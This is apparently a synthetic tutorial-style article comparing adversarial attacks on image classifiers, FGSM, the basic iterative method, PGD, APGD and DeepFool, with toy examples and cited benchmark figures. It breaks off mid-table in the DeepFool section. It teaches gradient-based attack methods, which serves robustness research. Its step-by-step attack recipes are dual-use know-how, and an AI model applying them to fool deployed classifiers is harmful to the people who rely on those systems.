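# Adversarial attacks that stop at the decision boundary compared with attacks of fixed size: DeepFool, FGSM and the basic iterative method

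## Two aims of an attack: the most damage within a budget, or the smallest change that works

An adversarial attack slightly changes the input of a machine-learning model so that the model makes a mistake. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which are programs, usually neural networks, that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The altered picture, called an adversarial example, often looks unchanged to a person. Attacks matter for security, but researchers also use them to measure how robust a classifier is, since a less robust classifier can be fooled by a smaller change.

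The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM) try to do as much damage as possible within a set limit, while DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the class the network assigns it. Because their aims differ, they use the gradient differently. The gradient is a list of numbers that shows how fast some output of the network changes as each pixel value changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM, which takes one step of a size chosen beforehand. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced BIM, which takes many small steps of the same kind within a fixed limit. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced the method of that name, which estimates the distance to the nearest change of class at every step,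 moves that far, and stops once the class has changed.

### Logits, boundaries and norms

A classifier receives an image as a list x of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x has 3,072 entries. The classifier computes a score f_c(x), called a logit, for every class c and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest logits tie, and the predicted class changes when an image crosses it.

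The attack adds a perturbation δ to x, with one change for each pixel value, and a norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, max |δᵢ|.

The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations is smaller. Suppose one perturbation shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or about 0.03, and another shifts a single value by 0.5. The first is about sixteen times smaller in the ℓ∞ norm but more than three times larger in the ℓ2 norm, where its size is 1.74. Tests on CIFAR-10 usually limit perturbations to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same limits.

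Keeping δ small rests on the assumption that a small enough change leaves the true class of the picture the same, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this way of limiting an attacker "highly limited", since real attackers need not respect a norm. They still defend it because it is precise enough to test, and because a classifier that fails against norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too.

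FGSM, BIM and DeepFool are all white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the network completely and can compute its gradients. Their basic forms are also untargeted, so they succeed if the network predicts any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

### The two problems

Write y for the true class and L for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. The usual choice of L is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. A fixed-budget attack takes a limit ε, the budget, and tries to solve this problem:

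> maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack swaps the goal and the constraint:

> minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to: the class with the highest logit at x + δ is not y

In both problems x + δ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimal-perturbation problem for neural networks in 2013, in the paper that named adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used it to define a classifier's robustness at an image as the ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Their constraint compares the new class with the original prediction, while the version above compares it with the true class. The two agree on every image the classifier gets right, but on an image it already gets wrong, the true-class version gives a minimal distance of zero.

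Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, treat both problems as parts of a single problem with two competing goals, causing a confident mistake and keeping the perturbation small. The fixed-budget problem limits the perturbation's size and seeks the most confident mistake, while the minimum-norm problem requires only a change of class and seeks the smallest perturbation. For example, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.7 when the probability of the true class is 0.5, and about 4.6 when that probability has fallen to 0.01. The classifier may have made its mistake long before the loss reaches 4.6, but raising the loss further still improves the result in the fixed-budget problem. In the minimum-norm problem, it only makes the perturbation larger than necessary.

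Both formulations need a smooth substitute for misclassification, because a change of class is all or nothing and has no useful gradient. DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, uses differences between logits. Fixed-budget attacks use the loss, but a higher loss does not always mean a wrong prediction. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly. Its prediction is correct. If it instead gives the true class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.46, its prediction is wrong, although the loss is lower. An attack that maximised the loss perfectly could therefore, in principle, miss a perturbation that works.

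### How minimal distances give the whole curve

Some perturbation within the budget ε fools the classifier on x exactly when d*(x) ≤ ε, where d*(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that fools it, counting a tie as a change of class. If d*(x) ≤ ε, that smallest perturbation fits the budget. Conversely, if any perturbation within the budget works, the smallest one is no larger, so d*(x) ≤ ε.

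Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images that the classifier still gets right under every perturbation within the budget. It therefore equals the share of images with d*(x) > ε. Scionis and colleagues use this share to define the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget.

In an invented example, a classifier labels five images correctly, and the smallest perturbations that fool it have ℓ2 sizes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can fool it on one image, so robust accuracy is 80%. It falls to 40% at a budget of 0.5, 20% at 1.0 and zero from 1.5 upwards. The five distances determine the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, whereas an ideal fixed-budget attack at 0.5 would give only the 40% figure. The median distance, 0.5, is the smallest budget that lets the attacker fool the classifier on at least half of the images.

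Getting a minimal distance from a fixed-budget attack takes more work than the reverse, because the attack has to be run repeatedly. Cinà and colleagues start with some budget ε and double it after a failure or halve it after a success. Once they have one budget that fails and one that works, they narrow the gap by bisection. Their search takes ten runs, which share one allowance of queries (forward and backward passes through the network). The search also relies on an attack that works at one budget working at every larger one. This is true of an ideal attack by definition, but not necessarily of FGSM, which always moves the full ε and can step over a region that the network misclassifies.

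### An attack gives only an upper bound

For a deep network, it is usually impossible to compute d*(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that works, exactly. An attack finds some perturbation that works, of size d(x) ≥ d*(x). Using d in place of d* can only raise the robustness curve or leave it unchanged, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. The tightness of the bound depends on the attack, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes, so a poor attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

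DeepFool aims to find the minimum-norm perturbation, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their method is greedy and not guaranteed to reach the optimum. They believe that its very small perturbations come close. Kurakin and colleagues likewise state that none of the fixed-budget methods they describe guarantees a misclassification.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when an attack fails, the classifier may be robust or the search may have missed a perturbation that exists. One common cause of a miss is gradient masking, where the gradient near the image points in a useless direction even though fooling perturbations are close by. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states a formal proposition that a model can violate the robustness property and still be declared safe by an attack with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Concluding that no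 fooling input exists because the attack found none requires an extra premise, for example that fooling inputs fill at least a certain share of the space, or that the search was provably exhaustive.

A bound from the other side requires a proof. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to some radius changes the prediction. Certified robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right and for which such a guarantee covers ε, is a lower bound on robust accuracy, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains. Certificates err in the cautious direction, since a loose one may fail to cover an image that is in fact safe. With invented figures again, the five images might look like this:

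| Image | Radius proved safe | True minimal distance | Distance found by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| E | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

At a budget of 0.5, the certificates cover only image E, which gives 20%. The attack fails on C, D and E, which gives 60%. The true figure is 40%, but in practice an evaluator sees only the 20% and the 60%. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs when they are available, but note that many proof methods work only on networks designed for them, and that checking even a modest ordinary network often takes too much computation.

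### Three choices in building an attack

Surveys have often sorted attacks by whether they are iterative. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), for instance, distinguish one-time attacks from iterative ones in *Adversarial Examples*. That division groups BIM with DeepFool without showing how they differ. It is more informative to compare attacks by where they take the gradient, what sets the length of each step, and when they stop.

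| Attack | Where it takes the gradient | What sets the step length | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | At the original image, once | The budget ε | After one step |
| BIM | At the current image, every step | A constant α; clipping keeps the total change within ε | After a preset number of steps |
| DeepFool | At the current image, every step | The estimated distance to the nearest boundary | When the predicted class changes |

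BIM and DeepFool both compute a fresh gradient at every step. They differ in step length and stopping rule, and these two choices are independent. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes a version of BIM that stops as soon as the class changes but keeps the constant step and the budget. This version does not use the whole budget on an easy image. Its step length still does not depend on the distance to the boundary, so the last step can overshoot the boundary by almost a full step. The version by Kurakin and colleagues runs for a preset number of steps, even if the image is already misclassified.

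### What "stronger" can mean

Researchers often call one attack stronger than another, and the word covers several measurements that need not agree.

A minimum-norm attack is usually considered better than another if its perturbations are smaller. The comparison is fair only if both attacks succeed on the same images. In the five-image example, the true minimal distances average 0.7. An attack that found the exact minimum for A, B and C but failed on the other two, which are harder, would average 0.37 over its successes. It would therefore look better than an attack that found the exact minimum for all five.

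A fixed-budget attack is usually called "stronger" if it has a higher success rate at a given ε. On a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean images, this rate is one minus the measured robust accuracy. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the rate depends heavily on the budget, so an attack can do well at one ε and badly at another.

An attack can be judged by how many errors it causes or by how confident the model is in those errors. Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a more complex model, got fewer wrong, 89.4%, but with an average confidence of 97.6%, so the two measures rank the models differently. An attack that stops at the decision boundary limits confidence, because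 the two top logits are equal there and neither class can have a probability above one half.

Transfer is the share of adversarial examples made for one model that also fool another, and *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports it separately from success rate and perturbation size. It matters to an attacker who cannot compute gradients on the target model and has to use a substitute. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses "attack strength" in another sense, to mean the number of iterations or queries, which measures effort rather than results. Even when attacks are compared on the same measure, their ranking holds only for the models tested. Carlini and colleagues caution that no attack is universally strongest, because each makes assumptions about the model that may not hold for another.

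## Attacks with the size set in advance: FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD

The fixed-budget attacks FGSM, BIM and projected gradient descent (PGD) all step along the sign of the loss gradient. They differ in how many steps they take and where they start.

### FGSM and the sum of many small changes

Write g for the gradient of the loss at the original image, with one entry for each of its n pixel values. Close to the image, the loss is nearly linear:

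> L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others are, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and the full size ε. The best perturbation for the linear approximation is therefore

> δ = ε · sign(g)

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Only the signs of the gradient matter. A pixel value with almost no influence on the loss moves just as far as the most influential one, because the ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change and the extra movement is free.

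If the budget is set in the ℓ2 norm instead, the best perturbation for the same linear loss is ε · g/‖g‖₂, which puts most of the change where the gradient is large. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as "Fast Gradient L2". Some descriptions don't clearly separate the two steps. For example, *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) gives the FGSM formula without the sign function. Taken literally, that formula makes the size of the change depend on the length of the gradient, so ε would no longer be the budget.

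Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why changes too small to see can have a large effect. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If each of the n inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the total increases by εmn. Each input still changes by only ε, however many inputs there are. For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the total increases by about 0.96. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it increases by about 47 with the same ε and m.

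The shift is large because the sign of each change is chosen so that the effects add up. If each input moved up or down by ε at random, the effects would cancel on average. With all weights of magnitude 0.01, the typical shift for the CIFAR-10 image would be εm√n, or about 0.017, more than fifty times smaller than the aligned one.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst case. The loss depends on the image only through a weighted sum of its pixel values, and it rises as that sum moves towards the wrong class. FGSM shifts the sum as far as ε allows, so it also raises the loss as much as possible. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

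Deep networks are not linear, so the derivation only motivates using the step on them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are close enough to linear for the step to work, because designers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. Their experiments support this. The maxout network's 89.4% error on MNIST came from computing a single gradient per image. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

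Those budgets are large by the standards of later work. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is about eight times the 8/255 now usual on CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by noting that almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so a person can still read the digit. Their CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it does not translate directly into pixel levels.

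### BIM: a new direction at every step

The derivation of FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide further away. BIM takes a short step, computes the gradient again and repeats. Kurakin and colleagues define it as follows:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Add α to every pixel value whose gradient entry is positive, and subtract α where the entry is negative.
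4. Clip every value so that it lies within ε of its original value and inside the valid pixel range.
5. Go back to item 2 until the preset number of steps is complete.

As a formula, with x₀ the original image, a single step is

> xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Kurakin and colleagues measure pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, clipping keeps a value that starts at 100 between 92 and 108. A value that starts at 3 can fall only to 0 but rise to 11.

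They set α = 1, so each step changes a pixel value by one level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16 and 36 for ε = 32. They chose this rule by judgement, so that a pixel could reach the edge of its allowed range without too much computation.

With ten steps of size 1, a pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit of 8 after eight steps, and clipping cancels the last two. The two extra steps allow a value to move backwards once and still end at the limit, since nine steps forward and one back make eight.

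Because the sign function discards the size of the gradient, steps near the decision boundary are as long as steps far from it, and only their direction changes during the run.

### An example in which FGSM fails at every ε

An invented classifier with two inputs shows what the fresh gradient adds. It predicts the original class as long as

> f = 1 − x₁ + 4(x₂ − 0.1)²

is positive. The inputs may take any value, the attack starts at (0, 0), where f = 1.04, and the loss rises as f falls. To lower f fastest from the start, both inputs must increase: the rate of change of f is −1 in x₁ and −0.8 in x₂. FGSM therefore moves to (ε, ε), where

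> f = 4ε² − 1.8ε + 1.04

This expression has no real root, so it is positive for every ε. Its minimum is 0.8375, at ε = 0.225. Increasing ε beyond that moves the input further back into the original class.

BIM with α = 0.1 and ε = 1.1 also begins with a diagonal step, to (0.1, 0.1). There the rate of change in x₂ is zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so after that only x₁ changes.

| Attack | Point reached | f |
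|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.225 | (0.225, 0.225) | 0.84 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.14 |
| FGSM, ε = 1.1 | (1.1, 1.1) | 3.90 |
| BIM after 1 step | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.90 |
| BIM after 10 steps | (1.0, 0.1) | 0 |
| BIM after 11 steps | (1.1, 0.1) | −0.10 |

After ten steps the two classes tie, and the eleventh step crosses the boundary. Both attacks have a budget of 1.1, and a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 1.0 is enough to reach the boundary. FGSM misses it because it uses a single gradient to choose the direction of its whole step.

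The result does not depend on the convenient choice of α. With α = 0.15, the first step overshoots x₂ = 0.1 and the second reverses it, so x₂ alternates between 0.15 and 0. BIM still crosses the boundary at the seventh step, at (1.05, 0.15), where f = −0.04. The alternation can weaken the attack when the budget is tight, as discussed later for PGD on robust networks.

### Accuracy against ε on ImageNet

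Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on the Inception v3 network, using all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They varied ε from 2 to 128 pixel levels. Even at the smallest values of ε, FGSM halved top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32, before sinking slowly towards zero at ε = 128. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites figures from Kurakin's group that match this flat stretch, with a top-1 error of around 63 to 69% for ε between 2 and 32.

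Increasing ε sixteenfold thus raised the error rate under FGSM by at most a few percentage points. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that FGSM adds noise of size ε to the whole image, so large values of ε work by destroying the image. People cannot recognise the destroyed image either, so the error rate is no longer a good measure of the classifier.

BIM did better than FGSM for every ε below 48, with finer perturbations that left the picture recognisable. Above 48 it stopped improving. The reason cannot be that no more fooling images existed within the budget, because a close relative of BIM found them. This variant, the iterative least-likely class method, uses the same α and number of steps, but moves towards the class that the network considers least probable. Kurakin and colleagues also report accuracies on small random samples of 102 images, which they prepared for a test with printed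 photographs. Before printing, top-1 accuracy was:

| ε | FGSM | BIM | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.3% | 28.4% | 20.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 36.3% | 28.4% | 1.0% |

Each figure comes from a different sample, and accuracy on the unaltered samples ranged from 71.6% to 85.3%, so small differences mean little. But at ε = 16, BIM left 28.4% of the images correctly classified, while the same kind of steps with a different loss left 1%, and that gap is too large to be due to chance. BIM can therefore fail because of the loss it maximises as well as the way it takes steps.

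The paper by Kurakin and colleagues presents BIM as untargeted and the least-likely class method as a separate attack. The later documentation for the ART library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), instead describes the original BIM as targeted at the least likely class.

### How much of the budget each attack uses

FGSM changes every pixel value by exactly ε, except where the gradient is zero or the change would leave the valid pixel range. It makes the full change even if a tenth of it would have fooled the network. BIM can change some pixel values by less than ε, because they can reverse direction between steps. In the two-input example, BIM ends with x₁ at its limit of 1.1 and x₂ at 0.1. The perturbation has the full ℓ∞ size, but its ℓ2 size is 1.10, compared with 1.56 for FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues observed at ε = 32 that the iterative methods do not always end on the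 border of the allowed region.

BIM is not designed to find a small perturbation. The original version can cross the decision boundary at the third step, for example, and continue raising the loss in the remaining steps.

### Versions of BIM that stop early

Several later papers describe a BIM with a different stopping rule. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran both versions in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. BIM-A stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, and BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps, many more than misclassification takes on average. They attacked only correctly classified images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

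| Images | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under BIM-A and BIM-B | ℓ2 size, FGSM | ℓ2 size, BIM-A | ℓ2 size, BIM-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.87% | 0.00% | 6.22 | 2.62 | 5.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.03% | 0.57% | 2.74 | 0.48 | 2.14 |
| SVHN | 3.29% | 0.00% | 7.08 | 0.83 | 6.56 |

The two versions of BIM fooled the network equally often, but stopping early made the average perturbation about half as large on MNIST, less than a quarter as large on CIFAR-10 and about an eighth as large on SVHN. This is the clearest evidence of the stopping rule's own effect, because both versions take the same kind of step. Much of the size of an ordinary BIM perturbation comes from steps taken after the image has crossed the boundary. For the same path and number of steps, stopping early can't lower the success rate, because it only removes later steps that might take the image back into the correct class.

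Papers use "BIM" to mean different things. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* and *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) both present early stopping as part of the method. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) and *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) distinguish BIM-A from BIM-B, and the latter paper adds that the fixed-length version is usually stronger but takes more computation. Readers therefore need to know which stopping rule a paper used before they can interpret the BIM perturbation sizes it reports.

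Attack libraries mostly follow the original version of BIM. The CleverHans report describes it with three settings: ε, the step length and the number of steps. Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, gives the same three for another library. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that the PGD code in CleverHans, ART and Foolbox does not check for success during the run, so every image gets the full number of steps.

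That wastes much computation on easy images. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet network with ε = 4/255 and steps of ε/4, starting from the original image. The median number of steps needed to fool it was three. After three steps, no pixel value has moved by more than three quarters of ε, so at least half of the fooled images crossed the boundary before any pixel reached its limit. On twelve networks trained to resist attacks, the median for the images that PGD fooled was two or three steps, out of 1,000 allowed.

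The step at which the class first changes is worth recording, even if the run continues. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tracked 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified clothing images per network. Networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves but differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first mistake.

*PGD-Imp* (2024) adds early stopping to PGD to make the changes harder to see. It varies the step length and, in the later iterations, stops as soon as the attack succeeds. It starts checking for success only when the accumulated change is large enough to survive rounding to whole pixel levels, since a smaller change would be lost when the image is saved as an ordinary 8-bit file.

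### What PGD adds

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, connected BIM to projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints. PGD takes a gradient step and then projects the result onto the allowed region, moving it to the nearest allowed point. For an ℓ∞ budget, clipping does this, so the PGD and BIM updates are the same. The paper also added a random starting point within the budget, and an attacker can restart PGD from many such points and keep the most damaging result.

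Random starts help because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and a path from the original image leads to only one of them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The peaks they found lay far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but were almost equally high. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

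Their results on networks trained to withstand PGD show how much the extra computation helps the attack. All figures are accuracies, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
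| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

On CIFAR-10, an evaluator who used only FGSM would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. On MNIST, the most thorough attack used 2,000 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM, and lowered accuracy by 6.3 points more than FGSM did. Adding steps and adding starts both made the attack stronger.

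A random start makes the perturbation large in the ℓ2 norm before PGD takes its first gradient step. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, a uniformly random starting point for a CIFAR-10 image lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.0 from the original, if the pixel range is ignored. That is twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. PGD with random starts is therefore poorly suited to finding small ℓ2 perturbations, even if it stops at the first success.

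Attacks called "PGD" may or may not use a random start. The CleverHans and Torchattacks libraries make it an optional setting, and Doldo and colleagues run PGD from the original image. ART implements BIM as ℓ∞ PGD without the random start. Two papers can therefore use different names for the same algorithm.

### Cycles, and the automatic step length of APGD

A constant step length can keep PGD from reaching the lowest value of f that its budget allows. The two-input example shows this with α = 0.15 but a budget of 0.9, which is too small to reach the boundary. Once x₁ reaches its limit, clipping holds it there, and the attack alternates forever between (0.9, 0.15) and (0.9, 0) without reaching the lowest point at (0.9, 0.1).

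Doldo and colleagues found such cycles often in real networks when PGD failed to fool them. PGD has no randomness or memory after its starting point is chosen, so an attack that returns to an earlier point must repeat the same path forever. They therefore stop the run at the first exact repeat. On one ImageNet network, this cut the total from 29.4 million steps to 2.6 million and left the measured robust accuracy unchanged, as it must. On two CIFAR-100 networks, it saved less than 2% of the steps because few cycles formed.

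Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed the constant step length. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) attack begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. At set checkpoints, it may halve the step. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps, so the attack searches widely at first and more finely later.

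APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since that checkpoint and APGD did not halve the step size there. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous movement, a technique called momentum. The attacker chooses only ε and the number of steps.

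APGD's step length therefore changes during the run, as DeepFool's does, but it depends on whether the loss is still rising, not on the distance to the decision boundary. The budget stays fixed, and APGD as defined continues to its last step even after the class has changed.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, using three step lengths, each with and without momentum. When all used the cross-entropy loss, APGD reached a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks. The average gain was small, with APGD leaving 54.00% of images correctly classified and the most successful PGD version leaving 54.84%.

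Changing the loss had a larger effect. When the attack maximised the highest wrong logit minus the true one, the same two averages fell to 50.42% and 49.46%. With cross-entropy, the gradient becomes zero and the attack cannot move if the network gives the true class a probability that the computer rounds to 1. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, which divides the gap between the true logit and the highest wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that rescaling the logits does not change the loss. With this loss, APGD's average was 48.53%.

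Doldo and colleagues dispute that APGD improves on a constant step. They tested seven CIFAR networks with 500 steps per image and the cross-entropy loss, and PGD with steps of ε/4 gave a lower robust accuracy than APGD on five of them. The largest gap was on a CIFAR-100 network, where robust accuracy was 45.02% under PGD and 56.48% under APGD. APGD did better on the other two networks, by 0.5 and 1.2 points. Gaps of more than ten points are hard to reconcile with the averages that Croce and Hein report, so differences in set-up may explain part of them. It is safer to conclude that a well-chosen constant step can match APGD, and that APGD's main advantage is that the user doesn't have to choose a step size.

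### Which of these attacks researchers use in 2025 and 2026

FGSM is still used as a baseline that takes little compute. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) recommends it for teaching and for simple benchmarks such as MNIST, and treats PGD as the stronger reference. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) makes FGSM the main gradient-based test in a task for AI agents, partly because it takes about as much compute as one forward and backward pass. Judging by the results above, FGSM would be too weak to be the only attack in an evaluation.

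PGD is the usual iterative attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark for evaluating defences. Most evaluations use a single value of ε, but *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) runs FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 at 35 values from 0 to 0.067 to trace a robustness curve.

The settings have changed since BIM. Multiplying the number of steps by the step length gives the furthest a pixel value could move without clipping.

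| Attack and source | Steps | Step length | Longest possible path |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM at ε = 8, Kurakin and colleagues | 10 | ε/8 | 1.25ε |
| PGD on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 40 | ε/30 | 1.33ε |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 20 | ε/4 | 5ε |
| PGD, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* | T | 2.5ε/T | 2.5ε |
| PGD, Durgule | 20 | ε/4 | 5ε |
| PGD, Doldo and colleagues | up to 1,000 | ε/4 | 250ε |

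From a random start, a pixel value may have to change by almost 2ε to reach the far end of its range, so a path of 1.33ε is sometimes too short. This may be one reason why 100 steps did better than 40 on MNIST. Evaluations in 2026 usually allow longer paths. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, uses 20 steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255, again a path of 5ε. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses steps of ε/10 and reports results after 20 and 100 steps.

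Most users run APGD as part of AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the current standard tool of the benchmark RobustBench. Two of the four are versions of APGD (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). Researchers often use PGD, which takes less computation, while developing a network and AutoAttack for the final test. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) monitors training with PGD and tests the finished networks with APGD and AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) picks the best version of each network with ten steps of PGD and reports its accuracy under AutoAttack. On the networks trained with that paper's own method, the other two attacks in the set did not succeed on any image where APGD had failed.

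## DeepFool: steps recalculated from the distance to the decision boundary

DeepFool computes the length of each step from the estimated distance to the decision boundary, so it needs no preset perturbation budget or step length.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each pixel value. It predicts one class when f is positive and the other when f is negative, so the decision boundary is the flat surface where f = 0.

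A perturbation δ changes f by w·δ. For a given ℓ2 length, f falls fastest if δ points directly against w, and each unit of length then lowers f by ‖w‖, the ℓ2 length of w. Bringing f down to zero therefore takes a length of |f(x)|/‖w‖, and the smallest perturbation is

> δ = −f(x) · w/‖w‖²

This formula projects x onto the boundary, moving it in a straight line to the nearest point. For example, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), f is 20 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the boundary is 4 away. The formula moves x to (0.6, 0.8), where f is zero.

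Unlike FGSM, DeepFool needs the size of the gradient, because dividing by it turns a score into a distance. An input with a score of 20 is far from the boundary if f changes slowly and close to it if f changes fast.

### Repeating the step when the boundary is curved

For a nonlinear classifier with two classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the gradient ∇f in the place of w and repeat the projection:

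1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute f and ∇f at the current point. Together they give a linear approximation of the classifier.
3. Move by −f · ∇f/‖∇f‖², which is the shortest way to the boundary of that approximation.
4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise go back to item 2.

The perturbation is the sum of all the steps. A two-input example shows how they behave. Let

> f = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4

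so that the boundary is an ellipse, and let the original class be the one outside it, where f is positive. The attack starts at (2, 1), where f = 4 and the gradient is (4, 8). The squared length of the gradient is 80, so the first step is −4/80 times (4, 8), or (−0.2, −0.4).

| Step | Point reached | f | Length of the step |
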